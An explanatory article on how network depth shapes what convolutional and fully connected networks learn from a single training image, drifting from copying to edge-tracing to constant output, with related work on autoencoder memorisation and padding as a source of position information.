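# Depth and simplicity bias in neural networks: why deeper networks can drift from copying and edge detection to constant outputs

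## What do depth, simplicity and a constant output mean here?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its input might be an image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and its output might be a class label or another image. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples. Two networks can match the same examples equally well and still behave very differently on an image from outside the set. Depth, the number of layers a network applies in sequence between input and output, helps determine that behaviour. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce a single picture of a handwritten "7". Shallow convolutional networks learned to copy almost any image, while very deep ones output the 7 whatever the input was. Which behaviour is simpler depends on the definition of "simple".

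### Networks and training

A layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to each entry, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual choice of activation is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in a layer's output is a unit, and the number of units is the layer's width. Leaving out the offsets, a network of depth d computes

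$$f(x) = W_d\,\psi(W_{d-1}\cdots\psi(W_1 x))$$

where the W's are the weight matrices and ψ is the activation function. Without ψ the matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so a deep linear network can represent nothing that one layer could not.

In a fully connected network (FCN), each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 × 28 pixels, so a fully connected layer from image to image has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filter at every position, and one 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights. Practical CNNs apply many filters in parallel. Each filter's output is a channel, and the number of channels corresponds to width.

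Very deep networks are hard to train without techniques such as residual connections and batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block whose weights are all zero passes its input along unchanged. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values to have mean zero and variance one across the current batch of examples. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* links the difficulty to the fact that, in random networks without normalisation, representations of different inputs quickly lose their independent directions as depth grows.

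Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random parameters, measures the error on the training examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. An optimiser is any rule that turns errors into parameter updates.

A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example exactly. Large networks can usually do this in many ways. Reproducing one MNIST image imposes 784 equations, one per output pixel, on the 614,656 weights of the layer above, which leaves infinitely many solutions. Copying the input satisfies the equations, and so does outputting the 7 every time, given suitable offsets. Both solutions have zero training error, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the architecture,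 the random starting point, the optimiser and any explicit penalty on the weights.

### Five measures of simplicity

The crudest measure is whether the output depends on the input at all. A constant function gives the same output for every input, like a spam filter that flags every message. Real networks are rarely exactly constant, so Zhang and colleagues scored them by degree. They correlated each output with the training image, which a constant function would produce, and with the test image, which a copying function would produce.

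Sensitivity describes how much the input must change before the output changes. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies functions that take a string of bits and return one of two answers, and counts the bit flips needed to change the answer. For an input of 101 ones, the majority function, which returns the more common value, changes its answer after 51 flips, while the parity function, which returns whether the number of ones is odd, changes after one.

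Description length is the measure closest to the everyday idea of a simple rule. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general procedure can calculate that length, so researchers estimate it by compressing a list of the function's outputs over a fixed sequence of inputs. The output list 01010101 compresses to "repeat 01", while 00101110 compresses much less. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the length of the data's description once the rule is known. A crude rule plus a list of exceptions then gives the shorter total for a small dataset, but as the list of exceptions grows, a longer, more accurate rule starts to give a shorter one.

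A function's frequencies are those of the waves that add up to it. Low-frequency functions change slowly as the input changes. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) summarise a function by the average frequency of its waves, weighted by their strength. A function with equal weight on frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5, and one with three quarters of its weight on frequency 1 and the rest on frequency 9 scores 3. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones.

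The last measure, effective rank, applies to matrices. The singular values of a matrix say how strongly it uses each of its independent directions. Ordinary rank counts a barely used direction the same as a dominant one, and effective rank corrects for this. In the standard form, which *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) applies to weight matrices, one divides the singular values by their sum and computes

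$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\sigma_i \log \tilde\sigma_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Two singular values in the ratio 9 to 1 give an effective rank of 1.38, although the ordinary rank is 2.

Numbers from different papers are not always comparable because conventions vary. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, drop the exponential, which turns that 1.38 into 0.33. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) squares the singular values first, which gives 1.07. The choice of matrix also matters. Huh and colleagues use a table of similarities between a network's representations of different inputs, taken just before the last layer. They explicitly claim simplicity only for those representations, not for the function the network computes.

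### Where the measures disagree

Teney and colleagues found that average frequency, compressibility and a related measure based on polynomials rise and fall closely together on random networks, so the disagreement between measures can be hard to notice there. The measures do disagree on some particular functions, including the ones that matter for the single-image experiment.

| Function | Depends on the input? | Description | Change in output as the input changes | Effective rank of outputs over many inputs |
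|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always output one picture of a "7" | No | Long: the whole picture | None | 1 |
| Copy the input | Completely | Very short | Steady, in proportion | As high as the inputs' own |
| Subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour | Only on local differences | Very short | Steady, in proportion | High |
| Parity of a bit string | Completely | Very short | As abrupt as possible | 1, since there is only one output |

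A network that outputs the same picture of a 7 for every input is as simple as possible by four of the five measures: it ignores its input, never reacts to a change, contains no wave except the flat one, and has outputs of rank 1. But the picture has to be stored, which takes 784 bytes at one byte per pixel before compression, while "copy the input" takes only a few words. Copying is also easy to build, since a convolutional layer only needs a filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros everywhere else. The ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, is only a small obstacle, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), so two channels can carry the positive and negative parts of a greyscale image separately.

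This conflict arises only because the output is an image. If the output is a single yes or no, a constant function needs one bit of storage and is the simplest on every measure. Much of the theory about random networks concerns yes-or-no functions of bit strings, so its conclusions about "simple" functions may not apply directly to networks that output images.

Parity has the opposite problem. A very short program can compute it, but flipping any single bit reverses the answer. De Palma and colleagues use it to point out that the insensitive functions random networks typically produce all have short descriptions, but many functions with short descriptions are sensitive. The chance that a random wide network computes parity shrinks exponentially with the length of the string.

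The neighbour-subtracting function is a simple edge detector. It outputs 0 on a plain grey wall and 1 where brightness steps from 0 to 1, and it responds everywhere on stripes one pixel wide. For a brightness wave of angular frequency ω across the image, it multiplies the wave's amplitude by 2|sin(ω/2)|, which is 0 for a uniform image and 2 for the finest possible stripes, so it passes high spatial frequencies and suppresses low ones. But its output is a linear function of the pixel values (doubling the contrast doubles the output), so it has none of the wiggles of a high-frequency function. "Frequency" can refer to variation across an image or to variation of the output as the whole image changes, and a network that behaves like an edge detector hasn't necessarily learned a function that is high-frequency in the second sense. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and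 Roelofs, 2021) distinguishes the two meanings and studies how they interact.

### Three claims under one name

"Simplicity bias" is also used to describe networks at different stages of training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines it as a tendency toward simple functions that random networks have even before training. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) use the phrase for a solution that grows in complexity step by step during training. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), it describes what a trained network relies on.

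The claim about random networks concerns the prior over functions, where a function's prior probability is the share of random parameter draws for which the network computes it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that simple functions have higher prior probabilities. Even if that is right, a typical draw need not give a simple function, because complex functions can be far more numerous. For example, only two of the 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits are constant. If each constant function were ten times as likely as each of the others, only about 7% of draws would give a constant function. The bias also doesn't hold for every kind of network. Teney and colleagues trace it to particular components, including the ReLU, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that it breaks down for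 some settings that practitioners rarely use.

The claim about the order of learning is that networks learn the simple parts of a task before the complicated ones. Spectral bias is one version. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review another in *Position*, in which networks first learn how the average images of each class differ, then correlations between pixels, and only later finer statistics. They point out that neither version is a straightforward generalisation of the other. The order also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović and colleagues describe how, in a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest component of the task first and then the rest one at a time, in descending order of strength. A simplified form of Muon, a newer optimiser that gives every direction of an update equal size, learns all the components at the same speed, so it finishes the weak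 ones first.

Simplicity can also describe the trained function. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports tests on datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label perfectly. The trained networks still classified perfectly after the complex features were scrambled, but scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to roughly chance, so they had been using only the simple feature.

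Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A network can learn the simple parts of a function first and still end up with a complicated one. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the training targets. The network came close to the clean target early on, then fitted the noise as well. The order of learning can still affect the result. In a toy task from Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD's hidden layer settled near rank 4, the true dimension of the task. The simplified Muon's hidden layer had a much higher effective rank, and its network failed on new combinations of inputs and outputs. This was one small linear model, and the researchers had to measure the final network to find the difference.

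A bias in random networks may or may not survive training. One reason to think it can is that generalisation does not seem to require gradient descent. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites work in which networks still generalised when their parameters came from other methods, including plain random sampling. But gradient descent can also reach functions that random sampling almost never finds, because it can make the precise adjustments they require.

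Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested more directly whether the effects of initialisation survive training. They varied only the size of the initial random weights in a nine-layer residual network and trained it to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps), accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, though every version fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Under Adam, another common optimiser, the spread was 4.3 percentage points, and under a well-tuned SGD recipe it disappeared. The experiment tests whether the initial scale still affects the trained network, which is a narrower question than whether a bias towards simplicity survives. A network could lose the effect of its initial scale and still carry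 other traces of the prior that its architecture imposed.

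## What do networks of different depth learn from a single image?

On an ordinary dataset, it is hard to tell how much of a network's behaviour comes from the data and how much from its inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the bias by training networks on a single image. They had expected every network to learn the constant function, and they thought it inconceivable that one image could lead a network to anything close to copying.

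### The set-up

Each network was trained to output the image it received, and the only training image was a randomly chosen MNIST "7". The training loss was the mean squared error, the average over pixels of the squared difference between output and target. Copying is a good test because information about every pixel has to pass through the whole network, and any missing information is visible in the output image. The networks had 784 outputs, one per pixel, which limits how far the results apply to classifiers, since a classifier outputs a label and can't copy its input.

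The main convolutional networks had 5 × 5 filters, ReLU activations and 128 channels in each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output layer). Two pixels of padding around the border kept the image at 28 × 28 in every layer. The fully connected networks had 2,048 units per hidden layer. SGD ran for 2,000,000 steps with no penalty on large weights. The learning rate started at 0.01 and was cut to a fifth of its current value three times during training. Because SGD had only one example to train on, the initial weights were the only source of randomness.

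Zhang and colleagues also worked out weights for each architecture that copy the input exactly, so no network failed to copy for lack of capacity. They then tested the trained networks on unseen digits, blends of two digits, pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, simple geometric patterns and random noise.

### Convolutional networks

CNNs with up to five layers, trained only on an image of a 7, copied unseen images such as shirts and stripes fairly accurately, apart from blemishes at the borders. The paper's abstract puts the limit for copying at 10 layers, and a 7-layer network in the appendix still gives an approximate copy, so the cut-off depends on how much distortion counts as failure. At intermediate depths, the outputs kept mainly the outlines of the input. At around 15 layers, the outputs began to shift from outlines towards the training image, and at 20 layers the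 networks output the 7 for every input.

Two heatmaps show how closely networks of different depths copy their input or reproduce the training image, a 7. Zhang and colleagues generated test images with a chosen correlation ρ to the 7 by adding just enough of it to random pixels to reach ρ, then rescaling the result to the same overall magnitude as the 7. Each row is a network depth, and each column is a value of ρ from 0 to 1. The colour gives the output's correlation with the test image in one heatmap and with the 7 in the other.

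At ρ = 1 the test image is the 7, so every network that fits the training image scores 1 on both heatmaps. At ρ = 0.3 a perfect copier scores 1 against the test image and 0.3 against the 7, while a perfectly constant network scores 0.3 and 1. Copying and constant output are therefore easiest to tell apart in the columns with low ρ. There, shallow CNNs matched the test image, very deep ones matched the 7, and those in between matched neither well. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a faint copy scores as well as a bright one, but plots of the squared error were consistent with these results.

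Zhang and colleagues described the intermediate networks as edge detectors from looking at their outputs. They did not measure edge detection, and low scores on both heatmaps are not evidence of it. A textbook edge filter multiplies each pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. When the pixels are independent noise, the filter's output has a correlation of 4/√20 ≈ 0.89 with its input, because noise has edges almost everywhere. A network that computed this filter would therefore look like a copier in the low-ρ columns. The intermediate networks apparently did something messier to noise, so "edge detector" is best read as a description of their outputs on digits, clothes and shapes.

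### Fully connected networks

The fully connected networks did not learn to copy their input at any depth. With one or two layers, their outputs on unseen images looked like random noise, with some of the 7 mixed in when the input resembled a 7. Deeper networks tended to output the 7, a tendency that was visible with three hidden layers and strong with nine.

The one-layer case has an exact solution. Take f(x) = Wx, with no offset or activation function, and write x̂ for the training image. The loss is ½‖Wx̂ − x̂‖², and its gradient with respect to W is

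$$(W - I)\,\hat{x}\hat{x}^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix. Whatever W is, this is a column vector multiplied by the row vector x̂ᵀ. Every training step adds a matrix of that form, so the final weights are W = W₀ + ux̂ᵀ, where W₀ holds the initial random weights and u is some vector. Now take an input v at right angles to x̂, meaning that x̂ᵀv = 0. The added term contributes nothing, and the output is W₀v, exactly as it was before training. For x̂ itself, fitting the data requires Wx̂ = x̂, which fixes u = (x̂ − W₀x̂)/‖x̂‖². Any input x splits into a part x∥ along x̂ and a part x⊥ at right angles to it, so

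$$f(x) = x_{\parallel} + W_0\,x_{\perp}.$$

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that the trained layer copies the part of the input that lies along the training image and multiplies the rest by its initial weights, which scrambles it.

Two pixels are enough to see it. Let the training image be (1, 1) and the initial weights

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The test image (3, 1) is 2·(1, 1) plus (1, −1). The trained network returns the (2, 2) part unchanged, and W₀ turns (1, −1) into (0.6, 0.5), so the output is (2.6, 2.5). Copying would have given (3, 1), and a constant function (1, 1). With initial weights of zero, the output would have been (2, 2), a brighter version of the training image. A linear network without offsets can't be exactly constant, because doubling the input doubles the output. The nearest it can get is to return only multiples of the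 training image, which requires a matrix of rank one.

Multi-layer linear networks moved towards that behaviour as depth grew, but they needed more layers than ReLU networks. Since depth adds no new functions to a linear network, the change must come from how gradient descent acts on a product of matrices. Depth also had a stronger effect than width. A linear network with three hidden layers of 784 units differed more from the one-layer behaviour than a network with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units, even though it had fewer weights (2.5 million against 3.2 million).

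The argument for noise fails in two-layer ReLU networks when both layers are trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the first layer and left the second at its random values, unseen images produced speckled noise. When they trained both layers, the outputs leaned towards the 7. In the first case, the updates still have the form ux̂ᵀ, so the output for an image at right angles to the 7 depends only on the initial random weights. In the second case, two images at right angles still activate some of the same hidden units because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the second layer has learned to produce a 7 from those units.

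*Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019) extends the one-image analysis to very wide nonlinear networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a similarity measure K between inputs that describes how such networks learn under gradient descent. After full training, the output for a test image x′ is

$$f(x') = \frac{K(x',\hat{x})}{K(\hat{x},\hat{x})}\,\hat{x} \;+\; \text{a random term from the initial weights.}$$

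When x′ is at right angles to x̂, the ratio is zero for a one-layer linear network, in agreement with Theorem 1. It is also zero for a two-layer ReLU network if only the first layer trains. If only the second layer trains, and the first has random Gaussian weights, the ratio is 1/π, or about 0.32, for images of equal magnitude. Such a network adds a faint 7 to its output even when the input has nothing in common with a 7. If a network's kernel measured all pairs of images as nearly identical, the ratio would approach 1 and the output would be close to the training image for every input.

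### Why a single convolutional layer copies

A one-layer CNN learns to copy because the training image almost completely constrains its weights. Its single 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights, and it must map each of the image's 784 patches to that patch's centre pixel. If 25 of those patches are linearly independent, the only filter that does this has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers training images with fewer independent patches. It bounds the mean squared error on a new image by

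$$\text{MSE} \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{m\,(m/C - r)}{C}\right)$$

where m is the number of weights, C is the number of colour channels, r is the number of linearly independent patches, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The filter for each output channel has m/C weights, so the bracket counts the directions in which the training image leaves that filter undetermined. For a greyscale image and a 5 × 5 filter it equals 25 − r. For a colour image m is 225, so the guarantee needs 75 independent patches, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 patches to draw them from. A blank grey image is a bad teacher. Away from the borders all its patches are the same, and any filter whose weights sum to 1 reproduces it, including one that blurs.

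The theorem covers only one-layer networks, so it doesn't explain the surprising result that the 5-layer CNN learns to copy. That CNN has 1,235,200 weights and the same 784 equations to satisfy, so only its inductive bias can account for the copying.

### How far the result holds

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment twice more on the same 7, then used a 3, a 0 and two colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a dog and an aeroplane, each as the single training image. Each time, the CNNs went from copying to a constant output as depth increased, and on the photographs the fully connected networks again went from noise to the training image. Because the runs were few and the comparison was visual, they are better evidence for the order of the behaviours than for the exact depths at which the behaviour changes.

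Varying the number of channels separates the effect of depth from that of network size. A 5-layer CNN with 1,024 channels and 78.7 million weights still copied its input, while a 20-layer CNN with 128 channels and 7.4 million weights output the 7. The 20-layer network still ignored its input when widened to 1,024 channels, which gave it 472 million weights.

Very narrow networks behaved erratically. Two channels are enough in principle to copy a greyscale image, but 5-layer networks with three channels often lost the middle of other images while still reproducing the training image correctly. At that width, the 5-layer and 7-layer networks tended to trace edges or contours, the 6-layer and 8-layer networks behaved quite differently, and networks with more than 8 layers failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was unlucky initial weights, which matter less when a layer has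 many channels.

The initialisation scheme also mattered at normal width. Shallow networks tended towards copying under every scheme tested. Kaiming initialisation, which draws larger weights than Xavier, left heavy artefacts in the output and made the deep networks' behaviour hard to interpret. With Xavier initialisation, deep networks again shifted towards a constant output. Larger filters and smaller training images also pushed CNNs towards the constant, while residual connections pushed fully connected networks towards copying.

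The optimiser matters more for interpreting the result. Zhang and colleagues compared SGD at three learning rates with Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam and Adamax, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. The resulting networks behaved very differently on unseen images. The shift with depth from copying to outlines to a constant output is therefore specific to a particular SGD setup, and may not appear in the same form under Adam.

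A constant function can't fit two different images, so training on more than one rules it out. With two or three examples, networks deep enough to learn a constant output from one image instead produced mixtures of the training digits, sometimes weighted towards one of them depending on the input. With all 60,000 MNIST training digits, even the deepest CNNs, at 24 layers, learned to copy their input, including patterns that were not digits. So very deep CNNs can learn the identity map by gradient descent, and the constant output appears when the training data are compatible with it. The fully connected networks copied new digits after training on 60,000 examples but still failed to copy other patterns.

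### Memorisation in autoencoders

At about the same time, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) with more weights than the data required, mostly using several training images. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* begins with the same one-layer linear network. If its initial weights are zero, the random term in Theorem 1 disappears, and a network trained on several images projects every input onto their span, the set of all weighted sums of those images. If the initial weights are large, the random term adds noise again.

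In the experiments on deeper networks, the output was repeatedly fed back in as the next input. A training image that the network reproduces exactly is a fixed point of this loop, and it is an attractor if nearby images converge to it. This happens when all eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian at the fixed point are below 1 in absolute value. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. Copying leaves every image unchanged and has eigenvalues of exactly 1, while a constant function maps every image to the fixed point in one pass and has eigenvalues of 0.

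Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-layer fully connected autoencoder on 100 MNIST digits and found that unseen images converged almost exclusively to training digits. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits mapped arbitrary inputs to a training digit in a single pass. With 20 training images, this is the closest equivalent to outputting a constant 7. They also trained a convolutional network on one CIFAR-10 photograph, and it returned that photograph when given white squares, noise or other photographs. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' CNNs, this network shrinks the image internally and then enlarges it again.

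They also proved that linear CNNs need a minimum depth to memorise. To return multiples of a stored picture, a linear network has to compare the whole input with that picture, so every output pixel must depend on every input pixel. A 3 × 3 filter carries information one pixel further per layer, so an s × s image needs at least s − 1 layers, however many filters each layer has. By the same reasoning, 5 × 5 filters, which reach two pixels per layer, need at least 14 layers for a 28 × 28 image. That is close to the depth of about 15 at which Zhang and colleagues' CNNs began to shift towards constant outputs.

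The agreement may well be a coincidence. A ReLU network with offsets can produce a picture without using the whole input, and even for linear networks the bound gives only a minimum depth. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained linear CNNs on two images of 3 × 3 pixels, where the minimum is 2 layers. Perfect memorisation would leave two eigenvalues at 1 and the rest at 0. With 128 filters per layer, the third eigenvalue was 0.99 at 2 layers, 0.70 at 5 and 0.08 at 8. The results were similar with a single filter per layer. Their rule of thumb for a sufficient depth is s⁴/9 layers of 3 × 3 filters, which comes to more than 68,000 layers at 28 × 28. The linear theory gives a reason why depth should matter more than the number of filters, but it doesn't explain why 20 layers were enough for Zhang and colleagues.

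In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) measured how depth affects attractors. They trained fully connected autoencoders on 100 MNIST digits until the mean squared error fell below 10⁻⁸, then counted how many of the digits were attractors.

| Hidden layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
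| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 26 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

All these networks fitted the digits almost perfectly, so they differ in what they do to other images. Wider networks had more attractors, but starting from 21 layers and width 128, adding five layers produced 27 more attractors, while quadrupling the width produced 19 more. In a larger test, a network with 10 layers and 1,024 units per layer stored 500 small photographs as attractors. Repeatedly feeding the network its own output, starting from 40,000 unseen photographs, revealed no other attractors.

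They also proved the result for one training image under special starting weights. For one hidden layer with activation function φ, the largest eigenvalue at the training image is vφ′(v)/φ(v), where v is the value that enters each hidden unit after training. In their worked example, with two hidden units and φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), v is about 0.929 and the eigenvalue is about 0.263. Five passes through the network would shrink a small deviation from the image to roughly a thousandth of its size. Other weights fit the same image equally well without making it an attractor, so the effect comes from training and not just from fitting the data. The effect was also less sensitive to the optimiser than the single-image results were. Attractors appeared in every combination of settings that reached a low enough training error.

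Having a training image as an attractor is still a much weaker effect than producing a constant output. One of their networks, trained on 2,000 digits, nearly copied a new digit after one pass and reached a training digit only after repeated passes. A deep network can therefore retain clear information about its training images even when its output after one pass looks like a copy of the input.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues question whether autoencoders should be judged by low error on new images, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by "generalisation". The identity map meets that standard perfectly but needs no training to implement. They suggest testing instead whether an autoencoder restores damaged versions of its training images. Given a smudged version of a training image of a 7, a network that returns the original 7 would pass this test, while a perfect copier would fail because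 it would reproduce the smudge. A single training image is equally consistent with both standards, so the experiment shows which function a network learns but not which it should learn.

Recent work has moved on to related questions, and the evidence for the depths at which CNNs change behaviour still seems to come from the 2019 runs. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) studies the same kind of loop in an autoencoder's internal representation and treats memorisation as one of several types of attractor. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained CNN classifiers on images with randomised labels or pixels. They found that as the training set grows, a network can need fewer passes through it to memorise every example, even when the examples have no structure in common, which would be odd if the network stored each example separately.

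## How does a deep convolutional network come to ignore its input?

To output the same 7 for every image, a convolutional network must lose the differences between its inputs. It must also draw a digit using filters that do the same calculation at every position. Zhang and colleagues looked for both steps inside their trained networks, using a simple classifier and pictures of the intermediate layers.

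### What the middle layers retain

The classifier tests whether a layer's activations can still be used to tell digits apart. Zhang and colleagues passed MNIST through a trained network and recorded the activations at one layer. They then took the inner product of each test digit's activations with those of every labelled training digit, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For each label, they summed the inner products for the training digits with that label, and they predicted the label with the highest sum.

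The baseline is the error rate from classifying raw pixels. A layer that copies its input should give the same error rate, and a layer with identical activations for every image should do no better than guessing, which is wrong about 90% of the time.

In an untrained 20-layer CNN, the activations beyond the sixth layer were useless to this classifier. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, since each random layer mixes neighbouring pixels. In the other trained networks, the error rose through the early layers and then fell towards the output. The first few layers of the trained 20-layer network did slightly better than the untrained ones, but the network output the same 7 for every digit, so no classifier could tell the digits apart from its output.

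Each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer's, so it can't restore information that the previous layer lacked. If the error falls from one layer to the next, the earlier layer still held the information, but in a form the classifier couldn't use. Zhang and colleagues describe the falling error as a recovery of lost information, which can't be literally true, but they acknowledge that their classifier can miss information in this way.

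For example, suppose there are 11 training images of one digit, all with activations (10, 2), and 10 images of another digit, all with activations (10, 0). The second number separates the digits perfectly. But a new image with activations (10, 0) scores 11 × 100 = 1,100 for the wrong digit and 10 × 100 = 1,000 for the right one, because the large shared component outweighs the small informative one. ReLU activations are never negative, so a large shared component is likely, and high error in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the information has been lost.

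Images of the layers are consistent with the curves. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues reduced the channels to one image showing the strongest spatial pattern across them. In the untrained network, the input's shape disappeared after about 8 layers. A trained 7-layer network kept it visible throughout. In a trained 14-layer network, which did not learn to copy, recognisable structure returned in the later layers. In the trained 20-layer network, the input faded out and the digit 7 then formed from a blank image, but the activations around layer 8 were slightly clearer than in the untrained network.

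They also fed test images directly into the later layers. These layers normally receive 128 different channels, but here they received one greyscale image repeated 128 times. The last 10 layers of the 20-layer network still began to produce a 7, which suggests that the upper half of the network depends very little on the lower half's output.

### Edge detection as partial information

Zhang and colleagues use the same measurements to explain why networks of intermediate depth trace outlines. On their account, training has to link the input to the output through middle layers that start out blurred. If the network is not too deep, training succeeds and the network copies its input. In a deeper network, the later layers have only partial information about the input, and the network behaves like an edge detector. At 20 layers, training fails to link the input to the output, and the network learns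 the constant function instead.

This explanation fits the curves, but no experiment isolates it. A direct test would hold depth fixed and vary how much information reaches the later layers. The classifier's results can't confirm the explanation or rule it out because they only measure whether digits are distinguishable, and an outline may identify a digit nearly as well as the full picture.

The account also doesn't explain why partial information takes the form of edges. Smoothing removes fine detail first, so one might expect a blurred copy instead. A network could get outlines by subtracting a heavily blurred version of the image from a lightly blurred one, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether their networks do this.

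One of their tests does show a change in the later layers, but not its cause. When they fed images into the final layer alone, the results became clearly different at 15 layers, the depth where the full networks start to shift from outlines to the 7.

### Drawing a digit with shared filters

A fully connected network can easily output the same picture of a 7 for every input. Each output pixel has its own offset, so the network can set the last layer's weights to zero and store the picture in the offsets. A CNN can't do this because all the pixels in an output channel share one offset. If its last layer's weights were zero, it would output a uniform grey square.

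To draw a 7 regardless of the input, a CNN must treat some positions differently from others. Since the output must not depend on the input's content, the only source of this difference is the border, where the network pads each layer's image with zeros so that the filters have something to multiply beyond the edge.

If a layer's activations all equal 1, a 5 × 5 filter whose weights all equal 1 outputs 25 in the interior. At the middle of an edge, two of the filter's five columns (or rows) fall on the zero padding, so it outputs 15, and in a corner it outputs 9. A filter with ones only in its two left-hand columns outputs 10 in the interior, 0 at the left edge and 10 at the right edge, which distinguishes the left edge from the right. Later layers can use these differences. Even a black background differs from the padding in these experiments, because Zhang and colleagues standardised the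 pixel values, which changed black to about −0.42 while the padding stayed at 0.

A CNN can output the same non-uniform image for every input only because of the image border. Suppose the padding wrapped around, so that the left edge continued into the right edge and the top into the bottom. Shifting the input would then shift the output by the same amount. But a constant function gives the same output for the shifted input, so its output would have to equal every shifted copy of itself. Only a uniform image does, so a CNN with wrap-around padding cannot output the same image of a 7 for every input, however deep it is.

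Zhang and colleagues found signs of the border's role when they changed the size of the test images. On inputs larger than the training image, the output of their 20-layer network changed smoothly and showed a 7 in a fixed position relative to the corners. Pictures of the intermediate layers showed the pattern growing inwards from the boundary over the last several layers. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the type of padding, so their evidence for this mechanism is visual.

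In *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared results with and without zero padding in StyleGAN2, a convolutional image generator that starts from a small learned array. They replaced the array with a single repeated number, which removed its information about position. The generator still produced images with structured borders when it used zero padding, but without padding it filled the whole image with a uniform colour or repeated pattern.

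Image classifiers pick up position from padding too. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze a trained VGG16 classifier and fitted one extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from its activations. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true positions. Removing the padding lowered the correlation to 0.38, so padding supplied much of the information but perhaps not all of it. When the extra layer used only one block of layers at a time, the correlation rose steadily from 0.10 for the first block to 0.66 for the fifth. Some of the rise could be because later blocks mostly have more channels, but the fifth block did better than the fourth with the same number.

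A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding carries more position information than other common types of padding, and that the border affects every region of the image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) uses the same cue in a theory of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. In the theory, a patch that overlaps the padding can only turn into training patches with the same overlap, so the corners and edges of a generated image come from the matching parts of training images.

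### How far the border reaches

The border can affect a pixel only if the network has enough layers to connect them. A 5 × 5 filter extends 2 pixels either side of its centre, so the border's influence reaches the outermost 2 pixels on each side in the first layer and 2 pixels further in with each additional layer. The middle of a 28-pixel-wide image is 14 pixels from the edge, so the border can affect it only in networks with at least 7 layers. This arithmetic is not in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their filter size and padding.

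| Layers | Pixels reached from each side | Central block out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 × 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 × 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 × 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 × 4 |
| 7 | 14 | None |

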